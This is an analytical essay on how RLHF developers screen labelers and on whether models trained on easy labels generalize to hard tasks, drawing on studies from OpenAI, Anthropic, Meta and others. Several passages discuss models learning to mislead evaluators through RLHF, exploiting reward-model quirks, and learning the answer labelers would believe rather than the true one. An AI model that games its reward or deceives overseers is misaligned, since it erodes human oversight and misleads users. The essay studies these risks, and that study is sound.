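1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b*))).

This is the Rasch formula with a second output in place of an item. The standard form has no term for the labeler, so the best labeler's choice counts as much as the worst labeler's. Developers can allow for differences in skill only by choosing whom to hire and whose labels to keep.

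### How three developers chose their labelers

Four papers published between 2020 and 2023, two from OpenAI and one each from Anthropic and Meta, describe how the companies chose labelers. The companies may use quite different methods now.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained OpenAI models to summarize Reddit posts. New labelers did paid training on a shared set of comparisons, and for some of these they learned immediately which summary the researchers preferred and why. OpenAI kept the labelers who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. The researchers continued to measure agreement during the project and fired the labelers who did worst.

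*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to label data for InstructGPT, a later model that had to follow many kinds of instructions, some on sensitive subjects. Applicants flagged sensitive text, ranked outputs by quality and wrote answers to sensitive prompts. They also listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. The researchers looked for 75% agreement with their own answers on the first two tasks and an average score of 6 out of 7 on the third, but they did not apply these cutoffs strictly.

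Anthropic chose labelers by their writing instead of their judgments. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) conjectured that people who wrote well and had more interesting conversations with the AI would also be better judges of its replies. They invited Americans with Mechanical Turk's Masters badge. Workers with that badge did well on the easy cattle-labeling job and badly on the hard one. Bai and colleagues then reviewed the roughly 20 people who had supplied about 80% of the data and kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied.

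Meta used the most elaborate process. According to *Llama 2* (2023), applicants took four tests:

- The first covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, with a pass mark of 90% on the first part.
- The second had 42 questions on sensitive topics, ranking answers and writing them. Applicants had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers.
- In the third, applicants graded and ranked answers, and they passed if they agreed with Meta's team on more than 26 of 31 questions.
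- In the last, they wrote responses to at least six prompts, which Meta assessed by hand.

Meta's third test probably contained mostly clear cases. An applicant who agreed with the team 73% of the time, as often as Stiennon's researchers agreed with each other about summaries, would have only about a 5% chance of agreeing on at least 27 of 31 questions. An applicant who agreed 90% of the time would have an 81% chance. Unless Meta was willing to reject nearly everyone, its questions must have been easier to agree on than OpenAI's summaries. OpenAI's ranking test for InstructGPT was probably closer to the actual work because it used prompts from real customers.

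The four research teams describe how they chose labelers, but none reports comparing people's test scores with their later accuracy on hard comparisons. Bai and colleagues conjectured that good writers would also be good judges. They later found that their labelers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time on average, which they call poor, but that average doesn't show whether the better writers were the better judges.

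### Agreement with researchers

Most of these tests scored applicants by their agreement with the developer's staff. This is reasonable for short summaries. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary as one they would judge good, so a labeler who agreed with them was right almost by definition. Agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy when the researchers can easily be mistaken, as they might be about a long program or a medical answer.

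The researchers often disagreed with each other even about summaries. On one set of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. If every comparison had a right answer and everyone's errors were independent, the formula that Kurvers and colleagues used would put the researchers' accuracy at about 84% and the labelers' at about 90%. The four-point difference in agreement is smaller than its standard error, so it doesn't show that the labelers were better. But the calculation shows that accuracy can be much higher than the rate of agreement, even when agreement is fairly low.

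As comparisons got harder, agreement between researchers fell from about 80% to 65%. Labelers' agreement with researchers ranged from about 85% for the best labelers on the easiest comparisons to 65% for the weakest on the hardest. The range reflects differences between both labelers and comparisons, and difficulty alone could account for most of it. To learn whether the labelers who agreed most with researchers on easy comparisons also did so on hard ones, we would need each labeler's agreement rate on each kind. OpenAI had some of this data, since its researchers measured each labeler's agreement with them and knew which models had written the summaries.

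Even with those data, differences in accuracy between labelers would look smaller than they are on the hard comparisons, because the researchers' own answers would often be wrong. Under the same assumptions, if researchers agree with each other 65% of the time, a ten-point difference in labelers' accuracy appears as a difference of only about 5.5 points in their agreement with the researchers.

When the researchers discussed comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%. Some of the increase may have been deference, but it suggests that many disagreements arose because one person had overlooked something rather than because their tastes differed.

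High agreement isn't always a sign of good judgment, either. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired a second group of labelers from the same suppliers, without a screening test, to judge outputs but not supply training data. They agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened labelers, a gap that chance would not easily explain. The screened labelers may have noticed more, and so found more to disagree about, or the two groups may have judged different outputs. These figures don't show which group was more accurate, but there is no sign that screening made labelers more consistent.

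### Why the existing screens might be good enough

A developer could reply that RLHF works even without labelers who can judge hard comparisons. The tests do remove people who make no effort, since someone guessing at random would almost certainly fail Meta's third test.

The remaining mistakes may partly cancel out, because a reward model learns from thousands of labels. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, a single labeler agreed with researchers 72% of the time, and the most common choice of three labelers agreed with them 77% of the time. If all errors had been independent, we would expect about 78%. Labelers therefore seem to have made most of their mistakes about summaries independently, which lets those mistakes cancel out.

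Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT's reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers in their training data, which is about how often those labelers agreed with each other. For labelers outside the training data, the figure was 69.6%. Labelers who had not been screened preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's about as often as screened labelers did, so the model had not simply learned the tastes of the 40 screened labelers.

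Stricter selection might not help. Stiennon and colleagues tried excluding labelers with poor agreement, and the reward model did not improve. Low-confidence labels were less useful than others but still worth including. However, when choosing between reward models, the researchers tested them only on comparisons that labelers were fairly confident about. If they judged the exclusions the same way, they would have missed much of any gain on hard comparisons.

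Meta makes a different argument in *Llama 2*. Its labelers recorded how much better they thought their preferred response was, and Meta calculated how often its reward models predicted their choice. The table gives the results for the helpfulness and safety reward models, each on its own kind of comparison.

| Labeler's rating of the preferred response | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
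| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All comparisons | 63.2% | 64.5% |

Meta's labelers also agreed with each other more when the two responses were more distinct. Meta argues that accuracy on these distinct pairs matters most for improving the chatbot. This is plausible, since a wrong choice between two nearly equal responses does little harm. But labelers could have called one response "significantly better" in at most about a third of the helpfulness comparisons and a quarter of the safety ones, because a larger share would have raised the overall averages.

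Bai and colleagues at Anthropic avoided some of the difficulty by leaving out comparisons in which the labeler expressed only the weakest preference. They also chose conversation as the task because people find it intuitive and familiar. They expected human feedback to be most useful where people have good intuitions that are hard to turn into rules.

These arguments work well for close calls, but less well for hidden mistakes. A labeler's rating measures how different two responses seem to them. Someone might call an answer "significantly better" because it is fluent and detailed, without noticing that its central claim is false. The comparison is hard, but the developer will record it as easy. Choosing wrongly here does a lot of harm, because one answer is much worse than the other.

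### How low accuracy can go on hard comparisons

*HREF* (2024), which presents a benchmark for AI models, describes a deliberately easy screening test in which applicants had to judge at least nine of ten "easily distinguishable" pairs of responses correctly. The researchers hired 16 of the 50 people who took it. On the pairs they were hired to label, a labeler's choice matched the most common choice of three others 67% of the time, compared with 48% for random choices. Agreement was 59.5% for open questions and 74.3% for reasoning about numerical data, where an answer is easier to verify.

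People who passed the test still disagreed about some ordinary pairs, partly because they want different things from a poem or a list of ideas. We therefore can't convert the 67% into accuracy.

Accuracy is easier to judge on questions with known answers. GPQA, a test that Rein and colleagues released in 2023, contains 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarizes how people did on it. Highly skilled people from outside the relevant field got 34% right, although they spent more than half an hour per question on average and could search the web. Experts who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the field got 65%. Excluding questions that the experts later identified as flawed raised their score to 74%.

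Each question has four options, so a guess is right 25% of the time. If people either knew the answer or guessed, the outsiders knew it 12% of the time and the experts 53%. With the same knowledge, outsiders choosing between one right and one wrong answer would be right 56% of the time, and experts 77%. Accuracy at judging AI answers could be higher, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it, or lower, because a wrong answer might come with a persuasive explanation.

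The outsiders who answered GPQA's questions were capable and careful, so most of them would presumably have passed an easy screening test. GPQA is therefore good evidence that such people can score close to chance on hard items. It is an extreme case, though, because experts designed the questions so that a web search wouldn't help. It also doesn't show whether the outsiders who would have done best on an easy test did best on these questions.

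Researchers often test AI models on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 GPQA questions that two experts answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. Human scores on it therefore partly reflect how the researchers chose the questions. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, GPT-4 scored 39% on the subset when GPQA came out, and later models have improved substantially. As models improve, a labeler from outside the field has to find fewer wrong answers among more right ones, with little knowledge of the subject.

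People also miss flaws in easier material. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which evaluators looking for flaws in summaries found about 50% more when shown critiques written by an AI model. If the additional flaws were real, evaluators working alone had missed at least a third of the flaws present. The paper calls these tasks relatively simple compared with problems that require deep expertise. It adds that accurate labels for errors in long reasoning are expensive and slow to produce, which gives developers a practical reason to test labelers on clear cases.

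### How training moves errors to where labelers are weak

In RLHF, unlike in most kinds of work, the items change in response to the people judging them, because the developer trains the model to produce whatever labelers accept. Training tends to remove the flaws that labelers notice and leave the ones they miss.

Suppose 1,000 of a model's answers contain 80 obvious flaws and 20 subtle ones. Labelers as a group notice 95% of the obvious flaws and 10% of the subtle ones, and training removes each kind in proportion to how often they notice it. One labeler, Gil, notices 99% of the obvious flaws and 10% of the subtle ones. Another, Hana, notices 90% and 20%.

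| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious flaws per 1,000 answers | 80 | 4 |
| Subtle flaws per 1,000 answers | 20 | 18 |
| Share of all flaws that Gil notices | 81% | 26% |
| Share of all flaws that Hana notices | 76% | 33% |

Training has removed 78 of the 100 flaws. Both labelers now miss most of the flaws that remain, and Hana has become a better judge than Gil, although neither labeler has changed. A screening test made of obvious flaws would still rank Gil first. If Hana had been better at noticing both obvious and subtle flaws, she would have ranked first before and after training, but both labelers' accuracy would still have fallen.

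The example assumes that training never adds subtle flaws, which may be too optimistic. Bai and colleagues told their labelers that lying isn't helpful, but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. The labelers often preferred replies containing web addresses that didn't work. A model trained on those choices could learn to include more addresses, whether or not they work.

In a 2019 OpenAI project, Ziegler and colleagues trained models to summarize text. Their labelers preferred summaries that copied sentences from the original, so the resulting model mostly copied. The labelers thought its summaries were good, but the researchers thought they were fairly poor. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, reports that researchers later attributed the copying to low-quality feedback.

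Stiennon's team responded by training labelers more, giving them regular feedback and constantly checking agreement. The labelers came to agree with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. This is good evidence that developers can correct a weakness they know about. But the researchers could see at once that a summary was copied. If they had shared the labelers' weakness, measuring agreement would not have revealed it.

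The hardest comparisons in Stiennon's project were between two summaries from the same RLHF-trained model. The easiest were between a human's summary and one from a model that had not been trained with RLHF. We'd expect this if training removes the obvious differences first. But two summaries from the same model are likely to be similar anyway, so training may be only part of the explanation.

Developers can limit how much accuracy a reward model loses as the model being trained changes. Stiennon and colleagues reduced the model's reward as its behavior moved away from that of its starting version, to keep its outputs close to the kind the reward model had learned to judge. Meta collected new comparisons every week from its latest models, because a reward model can quickly become less accurate on unfamiliar outputs. Both measures help the reward model predict labelers' choices, but they don't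 help when labelers would choose wrongly.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic split their data in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and then trained a chatbot to score well on one of them. The two reward models gave similar scores up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used to train the chatbot gave higher scores, a sign that the chatbot was exploiting quirks in that model's half of the data. This test can't reveal mistakes that labelers make consistently, because both halves contain them.

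In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave evaluators 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model's output was correct on question-answering and programming tasks, then compared these judgments with known answers. They reported that RLHF made the models more convincing to evaluators but no better at the tasks.

In another experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model only when its answer was correct or its program passed every test. Its outputs became more accurate, but evaluators' approval rose only slightly or fell. In the question-answering task, the model had no incentive to explain itself well, so evaluators often said they were unsure. Wen and colleagues concluded that the imperfect reward used earlier had taught the model to exploit human weaknesses. If so, evaluators' approval was a poor guide to which model was more accurate.

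In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and experiments behind these results. They argue that much of the evidence may be due to major bugs, which made the training unrealistic and easy for the model to exploit. They corrected the problems in one experiment and found no evidence for the original claim. They don't dispute that training a model for human approval gives it an incentive to mislead people. The results in the other original settings remain uncertain, but for now Wen's experiments are weak evidence about how large the effect is.

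Chandna and colleagues also point out that the reward in the programming experiment used no human judgments. The model earned it by writing a program that passed the two easiest tests for each problem, so a program that passed only those two would have earned as much as a correct one.

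## Can a model trained on easy labels be trusted on hard tasks?

If labelers can't judge hard items reliably, a developer could ask them to label only easy ones, train a model on those labels, and rely on the model for the hard items. Researchers use the term "easy-to-hard generalization" for a model's success on hard items after training on easy ones.

If a model were trained only on easy labels, the developer could screen labelers with easy items without assuming that people who are accurate on easy items are also accurate on hard ones. But the developer would have to make a similar assumption about the model, that it will be accurate on hard tasks after training on easy labels.

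### Early evidence that easy labels can be enough

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on school science questions, high school and college science and mathematics, arithmetic word problems, and trivia that requires combining several facts. They measured difficulty in seven ways. Six were human measures: school grade, an expert's rating, the type of thinking required, question length, answer length and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh was based on how well weaker models learned to predict the answer.

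Most of the experiments used Llama-2-70b, a language model from Meta. In the simplest ones, the researchers put eight or ten solved examples in the model's prompt and then asked it hard questions. They calculated

gap recovered = (*E* − *U*) / (*H* − *U*),

where *E*, *H* and *U* are the model's accuracies on hard questions after easy examples, after hard examples and with no examples. The result was usually between 70% and 100%, and smaller models gave similar results. When the hard questions were at college level, eighth-grade science examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples 57%.

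These percentages compare two kinds of training and don't measure the model's accuracy. If the model got 50% of hard questions right with no examples, 60% after hard examples and 58% after easy ones, the easy examples would have recovered 80% of the gap, but the model would still get 42% of the hard questions wrong.

Training on easy labels can even work better than training on hard ones if labelers make more mistakes on hard items. Hase and colleagues simulated labelers who were wrong twice as often on hard questions. Easy labels gave better results once the error rates reached 10% on easy questions and 20% on hard ones.

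Hase and colleagues think that ten examples of school science help a model with college physics by drawing out knowledge it already learned from large amounts of text, since the examples can't teach it the physics. If so, easy labels will help only with hard items that the model already has the knowledge to solve.

### Training a solver or an evaluator

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) distinguished between training a model to solve problems and training one to evaluate solutions. They expected evaluators to do better on hard problems, because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. An evaluator can also check some long solutions one step at a time.

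One study used competition mathematics problems with five official levels of difficulty, treating levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. Models trained to solve only the easy problems did only slightly worse than those trained on all levels. On a test of mixed difficulty, the larger of two models answered 32.2% of the problems correctly after training on easy problems and 35.4% after training on all levels.

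The evaluator learned from easy problems to score each step of a solution. To use it on a new problem, the researchers had a solver write many solutions and multiplied the step scores within each one to get a score for the whole solution. They added the scores of solutions that reached the same answer and chose the answer with the highest total. For example, if three solutions scoring 0.2 each give the answer 12, and two scoring 0.4 each give 15, a majority vote picks 12, but 15 has the higher total (0.8 versus 0.6).

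This method beat a majority vote, and its advantage was larger on hard problems. It also worked for programming: when an evaluator trained on introductory problems chose among 16 programs, the share of interview-level problems solved rose from 3.3% to 10.7%. Easy labels therefore helped select solutions to harder problems, although almost 90% of those problems remained unsolved.

Sun and colleagues also used the evaluator as the reward model in reinforcement learning. The resulting model got 34.0% of the mixed test right, slightly more than the previous best of 33.0%, from a model trained on all levels. However, most of the improvement was on easy problems. The table shows results for models that had first learned from solutions written by ChatGPT or GPT-4.

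| Model | Accuracy on levels 1–3 | Accuracy on levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT solutions, before reinforcement learning | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| ChatGPT solutions, after | 53.8% | 16.0% |
| GPT-4 solutions, before | 28.2% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4 solutions, after | 45.4% | 14.9% |

The overall scores imply that the test had about 262 hard problems, so the gains on them are about three extra correct answers in the first case and seven in the second. With a different training algorithm, the model solved 16.0% of hard problems after training only on easy ones, but 10.7% after also training on hard ones that the evaluator scored. The evaluator's scores on hard problems were therefore useful for choosing among finished solutions, but these results give little evidence that they were good enough to train on.

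### Ten levels of difficulty

Hase's and Sun's teams divided items into two or three broad groups. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used ten in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, based on which questions models got wrong. They collected public leaderboard results for six datasets, covering 4,354 to 5,870 models per dataset. They then fitted the Rasch model, with AI models in place of people, and sorted each dataset's questions into equal bins from easiest to hardest.

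The researchers took seven models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained each model on one bin and compared its accuracy on the other nine before and after this training.

Models improved most on difficulty bins close to the one they had trained on. The benefit shrank for more distant bins, where accuracy sometimes fell below its level before training. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions in many subjects, models trained on the easiest bin did well on neighboring bins but got worse quickly from about the middle of the difficulty scale. Training on hard questions didn't reliably help with easy ones either. On one set of reasoning puzzles, models trained on the hardest bins became less accurate on easy questions.

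The pattern was broadly similar across the seven models but varied by dataset. Training on school science questions made almost no difference in any bin. Training on arithmetic word problems helped one model family in several bins but didn't help the other in most of them.

Some of the failures may have little to do with difficulty. The smallest dataset had only about 76 questions per bin, which may have been too few for the models to learn from. Kordi and colleagues left two other datasets out of their main results because bins of fewer than 55 questions seemed too small. Training itself can also make models worse. Every model got worse when trained on the solutions supplied with the competition mathematics dataset, so the researchers replaced many of those solutions with ones written by models.

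### Hard for people and hard for models

Kordi and colleagues also compared their difficulty scores with human measures such as school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. Most correlations were weak. The highest were 0.56 for answer length in competition mathematics and 0.49 for the number of steps in arithmetic word problems. But the correlation for the number of steps was −0.08 in competition mathematics, and the correlation for answer length was −0.28 in MMLU-Pro.

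One third-grade question asks what happens to a rolling ball when it is pushed in the direction it is already moving. It was among the hardest tenth of questions in its dataset for models. A college question about classifying a newly discovered enzyme was among the easiest tenth in another dataset.

These correlations probably understate how much people and models agree about difficulty in general. The human measures are indirect, since a long answer can be easy and nobody counted how many people got each question right. Each dataset also covers a narrow range of difficulty, which would lower the correlations. The school science questions run only from third to eighth grade, and the competition problems are all level 5.

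The mismatch between what people and models find hard may partly explain why Hase and colleagues got good results from training on easy labels. Labelers can reliably label questions that are easy for people. If human difficulty has little to do with model difficulty, those questions will include many that models find hard, so training on them will cover most of the range of difficulty for the model. But the mismatch also means that a developer can't use human difficulty to predict which hard items the model will get wrong.

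### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from what each team compared. Hase's team asked whether easy examples help nearly as much as hard ones, while Kordi's asked whether training on one difficulty level helps with another at all. If no training improves a model's answers to science questions, easy examples do as well as hard ones even though they don't help.

The distance between training and test items also matters. Hase's third-grade examples worked less well than the eighth-grade ones, which fits Kordi's results. So does an experiment in *Learning from Saturated Data* (Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2026), which trained a small model to do long sums using only questions it already got right every time. Its accuracy on hard sums rose from 10.6% to 29.3% after training on sums from the same range, and to 22.4% after training on strictly easier ones. The easier sums gave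 about 63% of the benefit, but the model trained on them still got more than three-quarters of the hard sums wrong.

The training method probably matters too. Kordi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), models practiced on easy planning tasks, and every method except plain supervised fine-tuning improved their results on hard ones, with reinforcement learning doing best. The hard tasks had the same form as the easy ones, and the models were less able to apply a procedure to tasks in a different form. In *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (2026), a model practiced on Rubik's Cubes scrambled with up to three turns and then solved some scrambled with four or five, which is a small increase in difficulty under the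 same rules.

In reinforcement learning, a model that solves a problem on every attempt earns the same reward each time, so it has no differences in reward to learn from. As models improve, this will happen with more of the items that people can label reliably. Kordi and colleagues cite work by Pikus and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on the hardest examples gave the largest gains and easy examples gave very little.

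*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) suggests that reinforcement learning does well partly because it focuses on medium-difficulty examples. In its experiments with models that interpret images, supervised training on hard images raised accuracy on similar images by about 7% but lowered it by 14% on an unfamiliar set. Training on easy images left accuracy on unfamiliar sets stable.

To compensate for the lack of differences in reward, Hiss and colleagues ranked the model's correct solutions by quality. For the sums, they favored solutions in which the model was least uncertain about each next word or symbol. When they instead let the model judge its own solutions to arithmetic word problems, one training method lowered its accuracy from 67.8% to 55.4%. The model's rankings tended slightly toward the reverse of a stronger model's rankings. A developer who replaces human labels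 with a model's judgments therefore needs evidence that those judgments are sound, even on problems the model can solve.

These newer results come mostly from small models, such as the 1.7-billion-parameter model Hiss and colleagues used. They are weak evidence about the strongest current models, which have far more knowledge and may need less help from training to use it.

### Solving hard items or applying the intended standard

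A model can fail on a hard item because it can't work out the answer. It can also fail because it has learned a standard its developer didn't intend, such as giving the answer labelers would believe rather than the true one.

Suppose each item has two possible answers, and labelers are right on 99% of easy items and 60% of hard ones. One model has learned to give the true answer, and another has learned to give the answer labelers would give. If both do this without error, they will agree on 99% of easy items. On hard items, the first model will always be right, but the second will be right only 60% of the time.

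Training on the easy labels gives no reason to prefer the first model. Both models match the correct labels, but only the second matches the incorrect ones, so labeling mistakes favor it. Stricter screening would remove some of these mistakes, but even perfect labels would leave the models tied, because they would give the same answers to every easy item.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) sets out three conditions for training a model on a task people can check and then relying on it for one they can't. Good performance on the first task must reliably indicate good performance on the second. This link must still hold when the model moves from training to use, and the model's performance must also carry over. The experiments by Hase, Sun, Kordi and Hiss mainly test whether performance carries over. They score answers against a key, so a correct answer suggests that the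 model could solve the problem and applied a suitable standard, but a wrong answer doesn't show which was missing.

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the two in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* by dividing a reward model's accuracy on new items by the best accuracy they could get by training on items of that kind. If a reward model scores 60% on hard items after training on easy ones, and could have scored 80% after training on hard ones, it has used 75% of its measured capability.

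In tests by Clymer and colleagues, reward models did well on some tasks they weren't trained on and failed on others. A model trained on easy visual puzzles correctly judged about 75% of much harder ones, where guessing would give 50%. Another, trained to judge answers about programming, correctly judged about 84% of answers on American history. But when an instruction mentioned a reward of $100 for answering incorrectly, reward models often preferred the incorrect answer. The researchers concluded that the models had learned to favor text resembling what people write on the internet, which usually leads to the same choice as following instructions. On 6 of the 15 most challenging tests, even the better training methods did about as well as guessing, or worse. The researchers chose those 15 from 69 because they were difficult, so failures would be less common in an ordinary selection.

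In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made sure their models had the necessary knowledge. They trained each model to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in a question and to make systematic errors when "Bob" did. In one dataset, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested it on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

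The best probe recovered 75% of the gap between the untruthful and truthful results, or an area under the curve of about 0.79, compared with 0.53 for the untruthful results and 0.87 for the truthful ones. Easy labels were therefore enough to recover much of the model's information about hard questions, even when its own answers were wrong. But the researchers had just trained the models on correct answers to Alice's questions, which may have made that information easier to find than usual.

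In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest test of whether a model applies the intended standard. They trained a probe on very easy statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to judge the truth of claims from a fact-checking website. Its judgments matched the claims' political leaning better than their accuracy, and most methods that used no labels failed in the same way. In another test, the methods' confidence was about as high for political opinions, which have no correct answer, as for mathematical solutions.

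This is good evidence that easy labels can fail to teach the intended standard. It is weaker evidence of how often this would happen in practice, because comparing numbers is very different from checking political claims, and a developer would normally choose easy items closer to the real task. The same kind of probe did better at distinguishing malicious computer commands from safe ones. Its area under the curve was 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

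### Hard items with known answers

Like the studies of human raters, all these experiments use hard items with known answers as stand-ins for items whose answers nobody knows. Clymer and colleagues compare this to testing aircraft parts in a wind tunnel.

A model tested on questions with known answers may have seen them in training. Hase and colleagues couldn't rule this out, so some of their models' apparent success may be memorization.

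A more basic problem is that when experts know the answer to a question, the answer they would accept is nearly always the true one. A model that had learned only to satisfy experts would get almost full marks on a test made up of such questions. The accepted answer and the true answer could differ on questions that experts get wrong, where a developer would most want to rely on the model. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method used on these harder questions could fail without anyone noticing until the consequences were severe.

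## Is checking a model on easy items like screening a human on them?

Developers test finished models on easy items, and requesters give raters easy gold questions, because the answers are trustworthy. Both then use the score on easy items to infer accuracy on hard ones. For a person, this inference relies on a lot of background knowledge. An employer who sees an applicant solve a calculus problem can assume that the applicant can add, because nearly everyone who knows calculus learned to add first. AI models don't learn in that order, so we need separate evidence about whether similar regularities hold among them.

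### Do models differ mainly in one ability?

Models that do well on one benchmark, or standard test set, usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared models' rankings on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks. A configuration is a model with a particular setting, such as how much it reasons before answering. The first principal component, the weighted total of scores that captures the most variance, accounted for 79.4% of it. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, puts the usual figure for human cognitive tests at 40% to 60%.

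Krakauer points out that models aren't independent draws from a population, since developers design each one to improve on earlier ones. Late models are better than early ones at everything, which raises all the correlations, so higher correlations among models don't show that an easy test predicts more about a model than about a person. Similarly, height would correlate with arithmetic skill in a school that taught children of all ages, but it would tell us little about which of two classmates is better at arithmetic.

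Two studies measured how much of the pattern this explains. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that scores on 19 reasoning tasks had an average correlation of 0.64, which fell to 0.48 after adjusting for model size. Zhu adjusted for release date instead, and the largest factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. Models therefore seem to differ in something general, but less than the raw figures suggest.

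Researchers disagree about how many other abilities matter. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and Conway, 2023) found three factors in 29 models' results: reasoning, comprehension and core language modeling. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes one large component and a borderline second one, which separates models good at tasks with many steps and tools from those good at interpreting images. In Zhu's data, three factors predicted a benchmark left out of the analysis better than one factor did, but the improvement was less than 4% of the variance, and with some prediction methods one factor predicted better.

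A single general score is therefore a reasonable starting point for choosing between models. It indicates how models rank, not how accurate each one is. Because the evidence comes from whole benchmarks that mix easy and hard items, it doesn't show that the models that score best on the easy items also score best on the hard ones.

### Does the pattern extend to a new model?

A new applicant for a labeling job comes from a familiar population, but a new model may come from a new training method and be stronger than every model researchers have studied.

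Kearns's thesis includes a test of this kind of extrapolation. For each of the 19 tasks, Kearns estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18, fitted a prediction to the lowest 80% of scores on that task, and used it to predict the top 20%. With Kearns's preferred method, the average squared error rose from 0.86 for the lower scores to 1.16 for the top ones.

The results behind that average were mixed. The error was smaller for the top scores on 13 of the 19 tasks, but it more than tripled on Temporal sequences and was ten times as large on Web of lies. Web of lies had also been the task least related to model size, so there was some warning of the large error there. A pattern learned from weaker models can hold on most tasks and still fail badly on a few.

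Krakauer found a possible sign that the general pattern is weakening. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among four models from late 2024 and 2025, when developers began releasing models specialized in reasoning. Four models are far too few to establish a trend, and the strong first component in Zhu's much larger, more recent sample is evidence against a general weakening.

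### Items that are easy for people but not for models

Screening on easy items also assumes that the person choosing them knows which items are easy. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested this with 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The models added numbers, solved anagrams, named cities near other cities, answered science questions and reformatted information. The researchers scored each item's difficulty by how often people expected an average person to fail it.

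The models were less accurate on items that humans find harder, but they were rarely reliable even on the easiest ones. No LLaMA model reached 60% on the easiest items, after allowing for guessing on the science questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard items, with no clear improvement on easy ones. It was an exception on science questions, where it was nearly perfect up to medium difficulty.

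The researchers also asked people to check the models' answers. People often accepted wrong answers, and the chance that a model made an error and the person missed it was low only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams. More capable models declined fewer questions and gave plausible wrong answers instead. Someone who expects an easy answer to be right and checks it casually could therefore miss a mistake.

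These models date from 2020 to 2023, and the study excluded models that use sophisticated reasoning techniques. Zhou and colleagues later collected similar failures from o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, but these examples don't show how often such failures occur.

Studies of newer models have found weak to fairly strong agreement between what people and models find hard. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.67 between people's and models' accuracy across 160 reasoning items. On items that at least three-quarters of the models failed, people were right 48.7% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.38 for videos of physical events. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) compares people and models on deliberately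 confusing code. Small reasoning models' accuracy correlated with people's at 0.30 to 0.47, but the accuracy of models built for coding or following instructions did not correlate significantly with people's.

*KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) used an unusually good measure of human difficulty, the error rates of hundreds of thousands of examinees on 339 mathematics questions from South Korea's college entrance exam. Those error rates explained 27% of the variation between questions in models' average accuracy without extended reasoning, and 18% with it. These figures correspond to correlations of about 0.52 and 0.42.

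Part of that decline may be a ceiling effect. Gemini 3 Pro got 99.4% of the questions right with extended reasoning, so it made only about two errors, and human difficulty had almost nothing to predict. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), more than 90% of the models solved 70.4% of the questions in the third that people found hardest. Human difficulty can thus be a poor guide both because models fail on easy items and because they succeed on hard ones. A developer who wants to compare easy and hard items for models should measure difficulty with models, as Kordi and colleagues' results also suggest.

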